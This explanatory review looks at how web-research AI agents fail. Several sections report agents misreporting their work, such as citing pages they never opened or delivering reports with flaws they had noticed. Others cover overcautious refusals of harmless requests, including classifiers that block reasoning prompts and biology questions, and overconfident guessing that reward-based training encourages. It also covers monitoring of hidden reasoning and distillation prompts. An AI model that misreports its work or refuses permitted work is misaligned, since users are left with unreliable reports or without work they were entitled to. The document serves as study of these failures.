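In the other case, MiniMax-M3 cited a Volkswagen page as the primary source for a company's ratings. According to the log, it never opened that address, and its attempts to open similar ones failed. The figures must therefore have come from search results or the model's training. Rao and colleagues had no such log to narrow down the possibilities for the invented addresses they studied.

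The rates in the table may be too high because the judge could have been pushed to include doubtful cases. Software normally rejected its analysis if it listed fewer than 28 problems, and prompted it to try again and find more. On 50 runs that experts also labelled, about 85% of the failures the judge reported matched the experts' labels, and it found about 81% of the failures the experts had identified. Fei and colleagues don't report these agreement figures separately for invented results. Each system attempted each task only once, so small differences between models could be due to chance, but the gap between 3 and 36 is too large to dismiss that way.

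### What could reduce false reports?

Asking an agent to review its own work doesn't ensure that it will fix the flaws it finds. Fei and colleagues found that in 82.5% of the runs, the agent identified a serious flaw in its work and delivered the report without fixing it. In one case, an agent wrote in its review that its main finding was "uninterpretable" because the model it had used for comparison was almost certainly broken, but the abstract still opened with that finding. This is also evidence against deliberate concealment as a general explanation, since an agent trying to hide a flaw would be unlikely to describe it in the same report.

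The broken-tool tests suggest that training can help. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early method for training a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes the confession as a separate note that follows the answer. From this note, a reader could learn that the agent had skipped a check, but only if the model recognises that it did so and reports it.

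A scaffold already logs every search and page, so it doesn't have to rely on the model to report its work accurately. It could compare the report with the log and hold back any claim about the work that doesn't match. Fei and colleagues propose a comparison of this kind but did not test it. Some claims would be difficult to check, such as whether the agent weighed two sources carefully, but simple ones would be easy. For the chess report, the scaffold could count the posts the agent opened and write "nine of twelve" itself.

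## Why do agents refuse harmless research requests?

An agent may refuse a harmless request because the prompt seems to ask for the model's hidden reasoning, or because the topic seems dangerous, private or politically sensitive. These refusals differ from abstention, where the agent searches but reports that it found too little evidence. Nobody has published a good estimate of how often either kind of refusal interrupts ordinary web research. One of FutureSearch's researchers estimated by eye that refusals to answer made up 20–30% of failures on tasks requiring a numerical answer, but that would include agents that searched and gave up.

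### Asking a reasoning model for a thought

When Bosse and colleagues asked reasoning models to "generate a thought" before each action, as the standard ReAct loop does, the models often rejected the prompt, which broke the loop. The form of the prompt triggered the refusals, so a question about medical device recalls could fail as easily as one about chess accounts.

The team believes the models were guarding against jailbreak attempts meant to trick them into exposing their internal thought process. The team did not test this explanation and does not report how many prompts the models rejected or which models rejected them.

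FutureSearch reports, without further details, that Gemini 2.5 Pro once responded by inventing an entire agent trace. Gemini may have continued the pattern in its prompt, which contained a history of thoughts, actions and observations. Protecting hidden reasoning doesn't explain this well, because writing out a whole run is an unlikely way to reveal less. An invented trace is more dangerous than a refusal because, if the scaffold saved it as a thought, later steps could treat made-up search results as evidence.

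The team worked around the refusals by removing the separate thought stage. This did not lower performance for the models that accepted both versions, but it left the team with less to audit because the models' thinking was then hidden.

### Why developers guard the reasoning

Developers' statements support part of the team's explanation. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1-preview, explained why the company would hide the raw chain of thought. OpenAI hoped to monitor it for signs of trouble, such as a model planning to manipulate the user. Monitoring would only work if the model could write its thoughts freely, so OpenAI could not train them to follow its content policies and did not want to show users the result. Its other reasons for hiding them were user experience and competitive advantage.

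The competitive concern is distillation, or training one model on another's output. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, DeepSeek ran an operation of more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude. Some of the prompts told Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produced training data. ReAct prompts also have the model write out its reasoning, so wording alone may not distinguish a research agent from a competitor.

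Early enforcement seems to have relied on crude signals. In 2024, PC Gamer's *Please halt this activity* reported that Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, received a policy warning after telling one of OpenAI's new models *not* to discuss its "reasoning trace". Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, warns customers that trying to extract raw reasoning other than through the official summaries may breach its rules and lead to throttling or suspension. In a GitHub thread, *Enabling Reasoning Steps Feature in Compliance with AUP*, a business customer that wanted to show reasoning steps to its own staff described a warning from Microsoft, apparently about prompts such as "explain your reasoning". We can't tell from these two anecdotes how often harmless users run into trouble.

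This evidence shows that developers police requests for hidden reasoning, but not that this caused the rejections in Deep Research Bench. Breaking down the rejections by model would help test that explanation. Anyone who runs DeepSeek-R1 can read its chain of thought, so DeepSeek had little reason to block requests for it. If R1 rejected the prompt as often as o3 did, the explanation would look doubtful.

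### Do current models still reject these prompts?

Some do, and Anthropic now documents it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* covers models including Claude Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. These models run with classifiers, which are automated checks that can decline a request. One category of refusal is "reasoning_extraction", and its usual cause is a prompt that tells the model to put its reasoning in the output. Anthropic's examples include:

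- a "thinking" or scratchpad section for the model to fill in before it answers
- a "reasoning" or "trace" field in the input to a tool
- a running log of the model's reasoning.

An old ReAct scaffold could easily match one of these. The wording may also be in a tool description, where a developer might not look. Anthropic tells developers to change the prompt and recommends no alternative model for this category.

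Developers can still ask the model to briefly explain its answer, give its evidence and list what it did. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* adds that conversational questions like "why did you do that?" are unaffected. For a research agent, the evidence and the list of actions are more useful than the raw reasoning because a reader can check them.

The 2025 workaround has in effect become the normal design. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 can think between tool calls, which removes the need for a separate thought stage. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* says that GPT-5.6 can also reuse its reasoning from earlier turns by default. That may restore one advantage of written thoughts, which stayed in the context and could remind the agent that an approach had failed. Researchers who need the raw reasoning text can use OpenAI's open-weight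 models. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how to return it and notes that OpenAI's hosted models don't offer this.

### Refusals over the topic

When FutureSearch tested commercial products in 2025, DeepSeek with web search refused to say how many medals Chinese Taipei, the name under which Taiwan competes, had won at the recent Special Olympics. The question is harmless and has a public answer, so political censorship is the likely reason, but FutureSearch doesn't give one. It ran each product only once per question, so the case can't show whether DeepSeek would refuse consistently, and it also can't show whether the model or a filter around it was responsible. In its account of distillation, Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to create "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive queries, which offers some indirect support for the censorship explanation.

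OpenAI deliberately trains its models to decline requests for private details, such as a private person's home address, even when the information is online. According to the deep research system card, OpenAI is concerned that an agent can collect scattered facts about someone and combine them into a revealing profile. Before launching deep research, the company updated its policies, created new training data and added a blocklist.

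On 55 handwritten test prompts about personal data, the released agent scored 0.96 out of 1 for following the policy, and a version without the safeguards scored 0.69. On 200 synthetic prompts, the scores were 0.98 and 0.78. These scores show that the safeguards work as OpenAI intended, but not how often the agent refuses a legitimate question from a biographer or journalist, because the system card doesn't separate prompts the agent should answer from those it should refuse.

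OpenAI did measure wrongful refusal on a different kind of prompt, harmless requests that mention something dangerous, such as a request to translate "How do I build a bomb?" into Spanish. The table shows the share of these requests that each model did not wrongly refuse. The results come from the system card and OpenAI's o1-preview announcement.

| Test | GPT-4o | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
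| OpenAI's harmless edge cases, 2024 | 91.0% | o1-preview: 93.0% |
| XSTest, a public set of harmless edge cases, 2024 | 92.4% | o1-preview: 97.6% |
| Harmless prompts related to safety, 2025 | 71% | o1: 79%; deep research: 86% |

The reasoning models wrongly refused requests less often than GPT-4o in all three tests. A model that reasons about what the user wants may be less likely to react to an alarming word, though the models also differ in other ways. In the 2025 test, the deep research model was also slightly more likely than the others to comply with a harmful request, with a safety score of 0.97 against 0.98 for GPT-4o and 0.99 for o1. It may therefore refuse fewer harmless requests partly because it is more permissive in general. None of these prompts required a long search, so a 14% rate of wrongful refusal on deliberately awkward requests is weak evidence about everyday research.

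### Broader safeguards in 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected many false positives. When a classifier flags a biology request, the system sends it to a less capable model, Opus 5, in a switch called a fallback.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms, lab results and classroom biology should now mostly get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

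Anthropic justifies this caution by saying Fable 5 outperforms experts on some complex biological tasks and could substantially help someone make a weapon. Harmful and beneficial work can also look alike. Scientists grow dangerous pathogens to make live vaccines, and they developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A malicious user can disguise a request as this kind of research. Anthropic says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

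That is a reasonable case for starting with a broad filter, especially since most blocked users still get an answer from a capable model. The filter mainly harms people in a few professions, who can't use the strongest model for their work. Anthropic runs verification programmes that give approved biology and security organisations less restricted access, but independent researchers may find it harder to qualify.

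Anthropic also says its false-positive rates are lowest for biology, the development of advanced language models, and reasoning extraction, and it charges for refusals in these categories even when they arrive before any output. But it defines a false positive as a block on content outside the area the classifier is supposed to cover. Dual-use biology is inside that area, so blocking a legitimate virologist's question presumably doesn't count as an error. The same may be true of blocking a research scaffold that asks for a written thought. The classifiers could therefore have a low false-positive rate and still refuse a lot of harmless work.

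OpenAI uses similar safeguards. Its guide to GPT-5.6 says that classifiers for cybersecurity and biology may block a response or pause it for several seconds. The guide adds that they may "occasionally intervene on legitimate work", but doesn't say how often.

Web-research agents are more exposed to these systems than ordinary chatbots because they read so much. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including search results, so a page the user has never seen can trigger a block. Even a very small error rate per page could add up. If a classifier wrongly flagged one page in a thousand, and the errors were independent, an agent that read 100 pages would have about a 10% chance of an interruption:

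1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

The rate of one in a thousand is purely illustrative, since neither company publishes a figure per page.

### What happens when a refusal interrupts a run

An agent writing a history of captopril might read a dozen pages without trouble, then open one about isolating venom toxins. If a classifier stops the agent there, the reader's result depends on how the system is set up.

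| Setup | What follows the refusal | Possible effect on the report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude app, default settings | An Opus model takes over and stays selected, with a notice to the user | A weaker model finishes the work |
| Claude app, switching turned off | The conversation pauses | No report until the user steps in |
| Developer interface, no fallback configured | The response ends, either empty or incomplete | The scaffold may mistake a fragment for a finished report |
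| Developer interface with fallback | Another model answers, and may handle later requests for about an hour | The author changes partway through |

The third case is the easiest to miss. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns developers that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so software that checks only for errors won't detect it. Resending the conversation without removing the cause leads to more refusals. In Anthropic's managed agents, the refused turn ends and the session goes idle.

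Falling back to another model keeps the run going, but the new model doesn't receive all of the first model's work. If the refusal comes partway through a streamed response, Anthropic passes on the text written so far but not the thinking from that response, so the new model may see a half-written section without the reasoning behind it. If the response isn't streamed, the new model starts that answer again without the partial text. Nobody appears to have measured how much report quality changes in either case.

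The switch can also distort research on the models themselves. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts in place of Fable 5 during some evaluations run in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The tool recorded this in a separate log event, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model they had tested. A research scaffold could avoid this confusion by noting in its report where a refusal occurred and which model wrote the text after it, since Anthropic's responses already include both facts.

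Sometimes a tool refuses a request, and the agent has to decide what to do next. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents questions they could not answer from the available documents, and had the search tool return a refusal instead of irrelevant passages. With this change, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained on an average of 83.7% of these questions, up from 24.4%, and their wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 together abstained on only 3.2%, up from 1.4%. Search-R1, a model whose training never rewarded answering "unknown", almost never abstained and still gave wrong answers 94% of the time.

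Those refusals concerned missing evidence, so agents may react differently to a block on safety grounds. Still, an agent may leave the gap out of its report even when a tool clearly refuses. For the two stronger Claude models, an instruction in the prompt worked better than the tool's refusal, but it raised abstention to only 17.3%.

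## Do agents know when they have no answer?

Web-research agents seldom report that they found no answer, and most state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. The agents that abstain most often also tend to give up on questions that do have an answer.

If chess.com never published its September post, a good report would add up the other eleven months and say that September is missing. Giving a total for the whole year without a warning would mislead the reader, and writing only "no answer found" would leave out eleven months of good data.

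### How to measure confidence

Researchers usually ask the agent to state, with each answer, how likely that answer is to be right. They sort the answers into bands by stated confidence, then compare the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were correct. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

calibration error = sum over bands of (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

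Suppose an agent answers 20 questions. It states 90% confidence on ten of them and gets six right, a gap of 30 points between confidence and accuracy. It states 50% on the other ten and gets four right, a gap of 10 points. Each group contains half the questions, so the agent's calibration error is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20 points.

An agent can have a low calibration error and still be unable to tell its good answers from its bad ones. If it gets 30% of questions right and states 30% confidence every time, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't help a reader decide which answers to trust. Conversely, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate but was still useful for ranking. A reader could reasonably trust an answer given with 90% confidence more than one given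 with 60%, without expecting 90% of such high-confidence answers to be right.

### Does browsing make agents overconfident?

OpenAI's benchmark BrowseComp, published in April 2025, asks for short answers that are easy to check but very hard to find. *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025) introduces a Chinese counterpart with 289 questions and tests more than 20 systems on it. It reports that search increased calibration error, as it had in BrowseComp. For example, DeepSeek-R1's calibration error rose from 59 points without search to 65 with it.

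R1 was probably less confident with search, even though its calibration error was higher. Its accuracy fell from 23.2% without search to 7.6% in DeepSeek's search product, which searched only once per question. A system's average confidence can exceed its accuracy by no more than its calibration error, so R1's average confidence was at most about 82% without search and 73% with it. If R1 was overconfident in every confidence band, which is likely with errors this large, its actual averages were close to those limits. Search would then have lowered its confidence by about 10 points and its accuracy by about 16.

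The other results don't show a general link between search and miscalibration either. OpenAI's deep research product had both the highest accuracy (42.9%) and by far the lowest calibration error (9 points). The nine search products had an average error of 49 points, against 67 for the fifteen models without search. These figures don't show that search improves calibration, because the products and models differ in many ways, but they make a single pair of DeepSeek results look like weak evidence that search harms it. The grading prompt also recorded a missing confidence score as 100%, which would inflate the error of any system that omitted one.

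Thinking seems to have helped. Without search, Qwen3-235B had an error of 80 points with thinking off and 67 with it on, and its accuracy rose from 8.0% to 13.2%.

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, ran a more controlled test of search. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, questions from HotpotQA and from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The model answered without tools, with a search tool, and with the search tool after reinforcement learning. They compared its confidence across these settings using only the questions it got wrong in all three.

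| Questions | Measure | No tools | Search | Search after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Accuracy | 15.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% |
| Natural Questions | Confidence when wrong | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA | Accuracy | 18.7% | 22.4% | 27.4% |
| HotpotQA | Confidence when wrong | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |

Xuan and colleagues describe this as a marked deterioration in calibration, a stronger claim than their results support. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose by 28 points and confidence on wrong answers by only 7, so the overall gap between confidence and accuracy probably shrank. On HotpotQA, accuracy and confidence on wrong answers rose by similar amounts. Search still made the model more confident in its wrong answers in this test, which matters to anyone who uses stated confidence to decide what to check.

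The same model became less sure of its wrong answers to mathematics problems when it had a tool for running code. Xuan and colleagues suggest the reason is that search results are noisy, whereas code returns definite feedback. That is plausible, since it is easier to mistake an irrelevant page for evidence than a failed program for a successful one. But the two tests also used different kinds of questions, so the tool may not be the only reason for the difference.

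### Calibration in 2026

More recent agents remain overconfident, though to very different degrees. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 hard questions about Korea. Every model used the same search service and could run up to 10 searches per question. The last column is the sum of accuracy and calibration error, which is the highest average confidence each model could have stated.

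| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.7% | 31.9 | 78% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 30.7% | 37.9 | 69% |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.7% | 27.1 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.0% | 17.7 | 48% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.3% | 23.7 | 47% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 12.0% | 47.9 | 60% |
| K-EXAONE-236B | 10.3% | 24.1 | 34% |

The most accurate model doesn't necessarily give the most trustworthy confidence scores. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's confidence was much closer to its own accuracy. K-EXAONE, a Korean model, was slightly less accurate than Qwen3.6 but had half the calibration error.

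The difficulty of the questions may have made the models look more overconfident than they would elsewhere. GPT-5.5 reportedly scores 84.4% on the original BrowseComp. A model whose confidence suits questions it usually gets right will look overconfident on a set where it fails more than half the time. But users also ask questions of unfamiliar difficulty, and a well-calibrated agent should lower its confidence when its searches go badly.

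### Questions with no answer

Half of DeepHalluBench's 50 short-answer questions are unanswerable, so the only right response is to abstain. Zhan and colleagues made these questions by changing a detail such as a date. They ran each question twice and counted it as correct if either run was correct.

| Agent | Answerable: correct answers (of 25) | Unanswerable: correct rejections (of 25) | Answerable: wrongly rejected (estimate) |
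|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3 (0.12) | 0 (0.00) | 7 |
| Grok | 6 (0.24) | 2 (0.08) | 3 |
| OpenAI | 7 (0.28) | 7 (0.28) | 4 |
| Perplexity | 4 (0.16) | 8 (0.32) | 13 |
| Qwen | 0 (0.00) | 18 (0.72) | 12 |
| Salesforce | 0 (0.00) | 20 (0.80) | 20 |

Salesforce's agent has the best score on unanswerable questions, but it shows no sign of telling them apart from answerable ones. It also rejected about 20 of the 25 answerable questions, judging by the last column, which subtracts each agent's correct rejections from all its reports of no answer. A program that always printed "no answer" would get half of the 50 questions right, while the best of the six agents got 40%.

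Gemini was near the other extreme and made no correct rejections. It reported finding no answer to about seven questions, all of which had one. An agent that can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones should reject the unanswerable ones at a higher rate. By this measure, only OpenAI's and Qwen's agents did better than chance, and Qwen's still failed every answerable question. Perplexity's agent seems to have rejected more answerable questions than unanswerable ones, although Zhan and colleagues also credit it with telling the two apart.

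These numbers are small, and the estimates in the last column could be off by a few questions because an agent's two runs sometimes differed. OpenAI's score of 7 out of 25 is consistent with a true rate between about 14% and 48%, so the test can't distinguish it from Perplexity's 8. But the gap between Gemini and Salesforce is far too large to be chance. The questions were chosen to provoke errors, and the agents date from 2025.

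The same problem appears in *Beyond Top-K* (2026), which compared ways of searching a document. One agent made up no answers to five unanswerable questions, but it also declined to answer eight answerable ones. The paper concludes that the agent was "simply a reticent system".

A bare rejection isn't always the most helpful response to a question with an altered detail. If a user gets a date wrong, the ideal agent would say that nothing matches every condition and then name the closest match. A score based only on whether the agent rejected the question gives little idea of how often agents do this.

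### Confident errors and hidden gaps

Long reports make missing answers harder to notice. In February 2025, FutureSearch tested OpenAI's new research product on six questions its own researchers could already answer, and published the failures in *OpenAI Deep Research* (2025).

When asked for the highest reported score by an agent on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, the product answered 17.5%. The right answer was 34.5%, achieved with the model o1. According to FutureSearch, the product favoured a figure that several sources repeated over the most recent one. On another question, it put Britain's excess deaths up to the end of 2023 at 2,730 per million people instead of 3,473. It had extrapolated from old data and looked for confirmation on sites such as Reddit, without consulting the full dataset from Our World in Data. The agent could honestly have reported that its figure was an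 extrapolation, or that it had not checked the full dataset.

The third case was a table of products made by Check Point, a security company, and the types of cyberattack they relate to. The agent listed 34 of 45 possible products and filled in five cells for each. Of those 170 cells, 118 (69%) were correct. A complete table would have had 225 cells, so the agent got only 52% of the full table right. Nothing in the table showed that 11 products were missing, so even a reader who checked every cell would not learn about them.

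Six questions can't show how often such failures happen, and FutureSearch chose to publish them because they were strange. Yet the same product had the best calibration on BrowseComp-ZH. One possible reason is that BrowseComp-ZH required a confidence score, whereas in a report the agent decides which doubts to mention. The product may be able to estimate its chance of being right and still leave that estimate out. If so, asking for a confidence score on each important finding might help, though it wouldn't reveal the missing rows. For those, the user would have to ask how the agent decided its list was complete.

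### Why training may favour guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers train and test models in ways that reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

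They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If *p* is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model with a 50% chance of being right then loses 1 point on average by guessing (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1), so it should abstain.

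Agents that can search still have an incentive to guess when their searches fail, because scoring by accuracy alone rewards a guess over an admission that they found nothing. The reinforcement learning described earlier has the same problem if it rewards only correct answers, because an attempt that ends in "I don't know" gets the same zero as a wrong one, while a lucky guess gets reinforced.

The argument shows what the scoring rewards, not how much of agents' overconfidence comes from it. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BAPO*, provide some direct evidence. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version that other researchers had trained to search by rewarding correct answers. Both had an instruction to say "I don't know" if they could not solve the question. On 80 questions, the results were as follows:

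| Response | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 41.25% | 51.25% |
| "I don't know" | 18.75% | 3.65% |
| Wrong | 40.0% | 45.1% |

The trained agent got more questions right, but it also gave more wrong answers, because it had almost stopped abstaining. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user. The trained agent scores better on plain accuracy, but worse if each wrong answer loses 3 points.

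### Does reasoning training weaken abstention?

The largest study of this question is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, and others leave out necessary information. For example, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram, but not the dog's weight. The models tested had no search tool.

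Two reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average than the models they were built from when faced with questions they should have declined to answer. They did worse even on mathematics and science questions, where they often made up the missing information. Letting them reason for longer raised their accuracy on answerable questions but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort settings were mixed.

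The chains of thought often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. This suggests that a research agent's run already contains some of the warnings users need, and that the model leaves them out when it writes the final answer.

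Two pairs of models are a narrow basis for a claim about reasoning models. The comparison also doesn't directly test training by reward, because both reasoning versions, s1.1 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, learned mainly by imitating written chains of thought. The Tülu 3 family of models provides better evidence on that point because its developers released a copy after each training stage. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention got worse after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers, which is consistent with the result for the search agent in *BAPO*.

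The decline isn't inevitable. OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that tasks were impossible, and it did better than o3 on the same benchmark. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model without making them much more likely to abstain when they shouldn't.

### Rewarding agents for abstaining

The obvious remedy, a small reward for "I don't know", can teach an agent to abstain on almost every question. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining. When they started from an untrained agent, it learned to abstain on 99.9% of questions and got none right.

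The formula for an attempt's advantage helps explain why such a small reward did so much damage. Suppose that 15 of 16 attempts at a question are wrong and one abstains. The formula divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is also small, so the abstention gets an advantage of about +3.9. In its place, a correct answer worth a full point would get the same advantage. Early in training, when most attempts fail, the agent is therefore pushed strongly towards abstaining before it has learned to search well.

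Zhang and colleagues address this by varying the reward for abstaining according to how often an earlier version of the agent answered each question correctly. If that success rate is *p*, the basic reward for abstaining is 1 − *p*^γ, where γ controls how strongly the training encourages answering. With γ at their preferred value of 0.2, this reward is about 0.02 for a question the earlier version got right 90% of the time, and 0.45 for one it got right 5% of the time. A further adjustment cuts the reward when the agent abstains more than expected.

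They applied this to an agent that had first learned to search from examples:

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Adaptive | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

The adaptive reward cut wrong answers by 16 points and right answers by 2, a trade most users would accept. A fixed reward also worked once the agent had some skill, but it lowered accuracy by about 4 points more for nearly the same error rate. The adaptive reward also protects against collapse when training starts from scratch.

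*BAPO* uses a simpler rule. An abstention earns 0.5 points only if none of the agent's attempts at that question was correct, and this reward is mostly off early in training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy fell from 51.7% to 50.5%, while accuracy on the questions it chose to answer rose from 51.7% to 57.8%. Liu and colleagues also found that an agent trained only for correctness failed about 77% of the questions on which their agent abstained, even with five tries. It answered the other 23% correctly at least once, so abstaining on those gave up a chance at a correct answer.

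Another option is to train the agent to state its confidence accurately and let the reader decide what to do with a doubtful answer. Xuan and colleagues reward an answer with stated confidence *q* as follows:

- right answer: 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²)
- wrong answer: −β₂ × q²

If the two weights β₁ and β₂ are equal, an agent maximises its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. For example, with both weights set to 1 and a 50% chance of being right, an agent that states 50% earns 0.75 on average, while one that states 90% earns 0.59. A right answer always earns more than a wrong one, whatever confidence is stated, so the agent has no incentive to give a deliberately wrong answer with low confidence. This training cut calibration error by up to 68% relative to other methods and kept accuracy competitive.

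All three studies used small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, and trained them mainly on Wikipedia. None shows that these methods would work on a commercial agent that writes long reports, where a single answer can be partly right and partly missing.

### Can instructions do the job?

Users can't retrain a commercial model, so they depend on prompts and tools to make it abstain. *Search Engines Never Say No* shows that these are hard to get right. It tested agents on questions whose answers had been removed from the search index. With an ordinary search tool, Claude Opus 5.5 abstained on only 0.4% of such questions from Natural Questions. It answered 41.6% correctly from memory and gave wrong or hedged answers to 52.9%. The scoring was strict, so some answers marked wrong may have been right.

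Telling Opus 5.5 to answer "unknown" when it had no supporting evidence raised its abstention rate to 21.4%. But correct answers fell by 19 points and wrong ones by only 2, so nearly all the extra abstentions replaced correct answers. Opus 5.5 may have abstained when it found nothing relevant but still answered when an irrelevant passage looked like evidence. Across the agents, 65% of wrong answers contained words copied from an irrelevant passage. The same instruction worked better for Claude Sonnet 5.5, reducing wrong answers by 5 points and correct ones by 4.

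Opus 5.5's result came partly from the instruction to withhold answers that it could not support. The study didn't test an instruction to give such answers and label them as coming from memory, which would keep the useful ones and still warn the reader.

The wording a search tool uses to report that it found nothing also affects how often an agent abstains. On Natural Questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained on 15.6% of the unanswerable questions with the ordinary search tool. A low-confidence warning above the usual results raised this rate only to 17.5%. Replacing the results with an explanation that the index might lack the information raised it to 34.2%, and adding a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown" raised it to 69.6%.

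Those tests assumed a tool that always detected when the answer was missing, which real search tools don't do. The best automatic detector in the study, a language model that judged each passage, reported a failure on 61% to 71% of unanswerable questions when paired with Qwen3-8B, but also on 28% to 36% of answerable ones. An agent that acted on these reports would make fewer things up, but it would also give up on many questions it could have answered.

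## Do agents follow what they find or what they already believe?

Agents often search for something they already suspect instead of following what they find, but one false page can also lead them away from an answer they would otherwise have reached.

Suppose the chess agent remembers a total for 2024 from its training. It might search for that number, find a forum post that repeats it, and never open the monthly posts. Its report won't show whether relying on memory or trusting a weak source did more harm. Researchers separate the two by controlling which pages an agent can find.

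### A web that researchers can edit

Nobody can delete a page from the live web to see how an agent copes without it. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, got around this by building a fixed collection of pages for BrowseComp's questions. BrowseComp comes with answers but no sources, so the team had to work out which pages supported each answer:

1. They gave o3 each question with its answer and asked for a list of clues, web addresses and supporting passages.
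2. They dropped a question if o3 gave no evidence or if their software could not fetch every page it cited. Some of the addresses were o3's inventions.
3. Student annotators checked the remaining pages and looked for missing ones. Of 1,266 questions, 830 survived.
4. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler searches, and the team added the pages that Google returned. Most of these are "hard negatives", which are on a related subject but don't support the answer.

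The collection contains 100,195 documents, with an average of 6 supporting pages and 76 hard negatives per question. When GPT-4.1 received all the supporting pages, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. When it had to find them itself, it answered 43.6% correctly, even with a good search tool and the ability to read whole documents. GPT-4.1 therefore has much more trouble finding the evidence than understanding it.

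### Three tests of where answers come from

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) asks whether agents discover answers by searching or mostly verify what they already know. It reports three tests, all on recent models.

The simplest test is to remove all of a model's tools. Without them, MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of BrowseComp's questions correctly at least once in four attempts, and the average across six models and four benchmarks was 38.9%. A model that knows enough can therefore answer many questions without searching, even when they seem to require it.

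In another test, the agents searched BrowseComp-Plus after researchers had removed every supporting page, leaving only the hard negatives and irrelevant pages. Six models had averaged 26.1% with no tools, again counting the best of four attempts. They averaged 6.2% with this search tool, and every model did worse.

The last test uses the full collection and traces where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries used information that came from the model's own reasoning, not from a retrieved page. The share rose above 60% later in the runs. When the agents found supporting evidence, they used it in their reasoning or answer within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time, depending on the model.

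*LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents guess from memory and use search mainly for confirmation, a pattern it calls "intrinsic knowledge dependence".

The query figures are weaker evidence for this than they look. After reading the March post, the chess agent might search for "chess.com closures April 2024". If no page has mentioned April, the test would presumably count this as the model's own idea, although the March post prompted it. Good researchers also think of search terms that haven't appeared in their sources, and we don't know how often people do this on the same questions.

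The low rate of evidence use probably also overstates neglect. Each question has about six supporting pages, and some are likely to repeat a clue, so an agent has little reason to mention every page. The agent may also use a page more than three rounds later. Some neglect surely remains, though part of it could come from the agent losing track of findings in a long run.

### Why did scores collapse without supporting pages?

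An agent that trusted its memory over the search results would have kept its original answers and scored about 26%. The fall to 6% suggests that the agents gave up many correct answers, or never offered them, when they found no support. This is consistent with agents searching for confirmation, but it is evidence against the idea that they stick to their beliefs when they don't find it.

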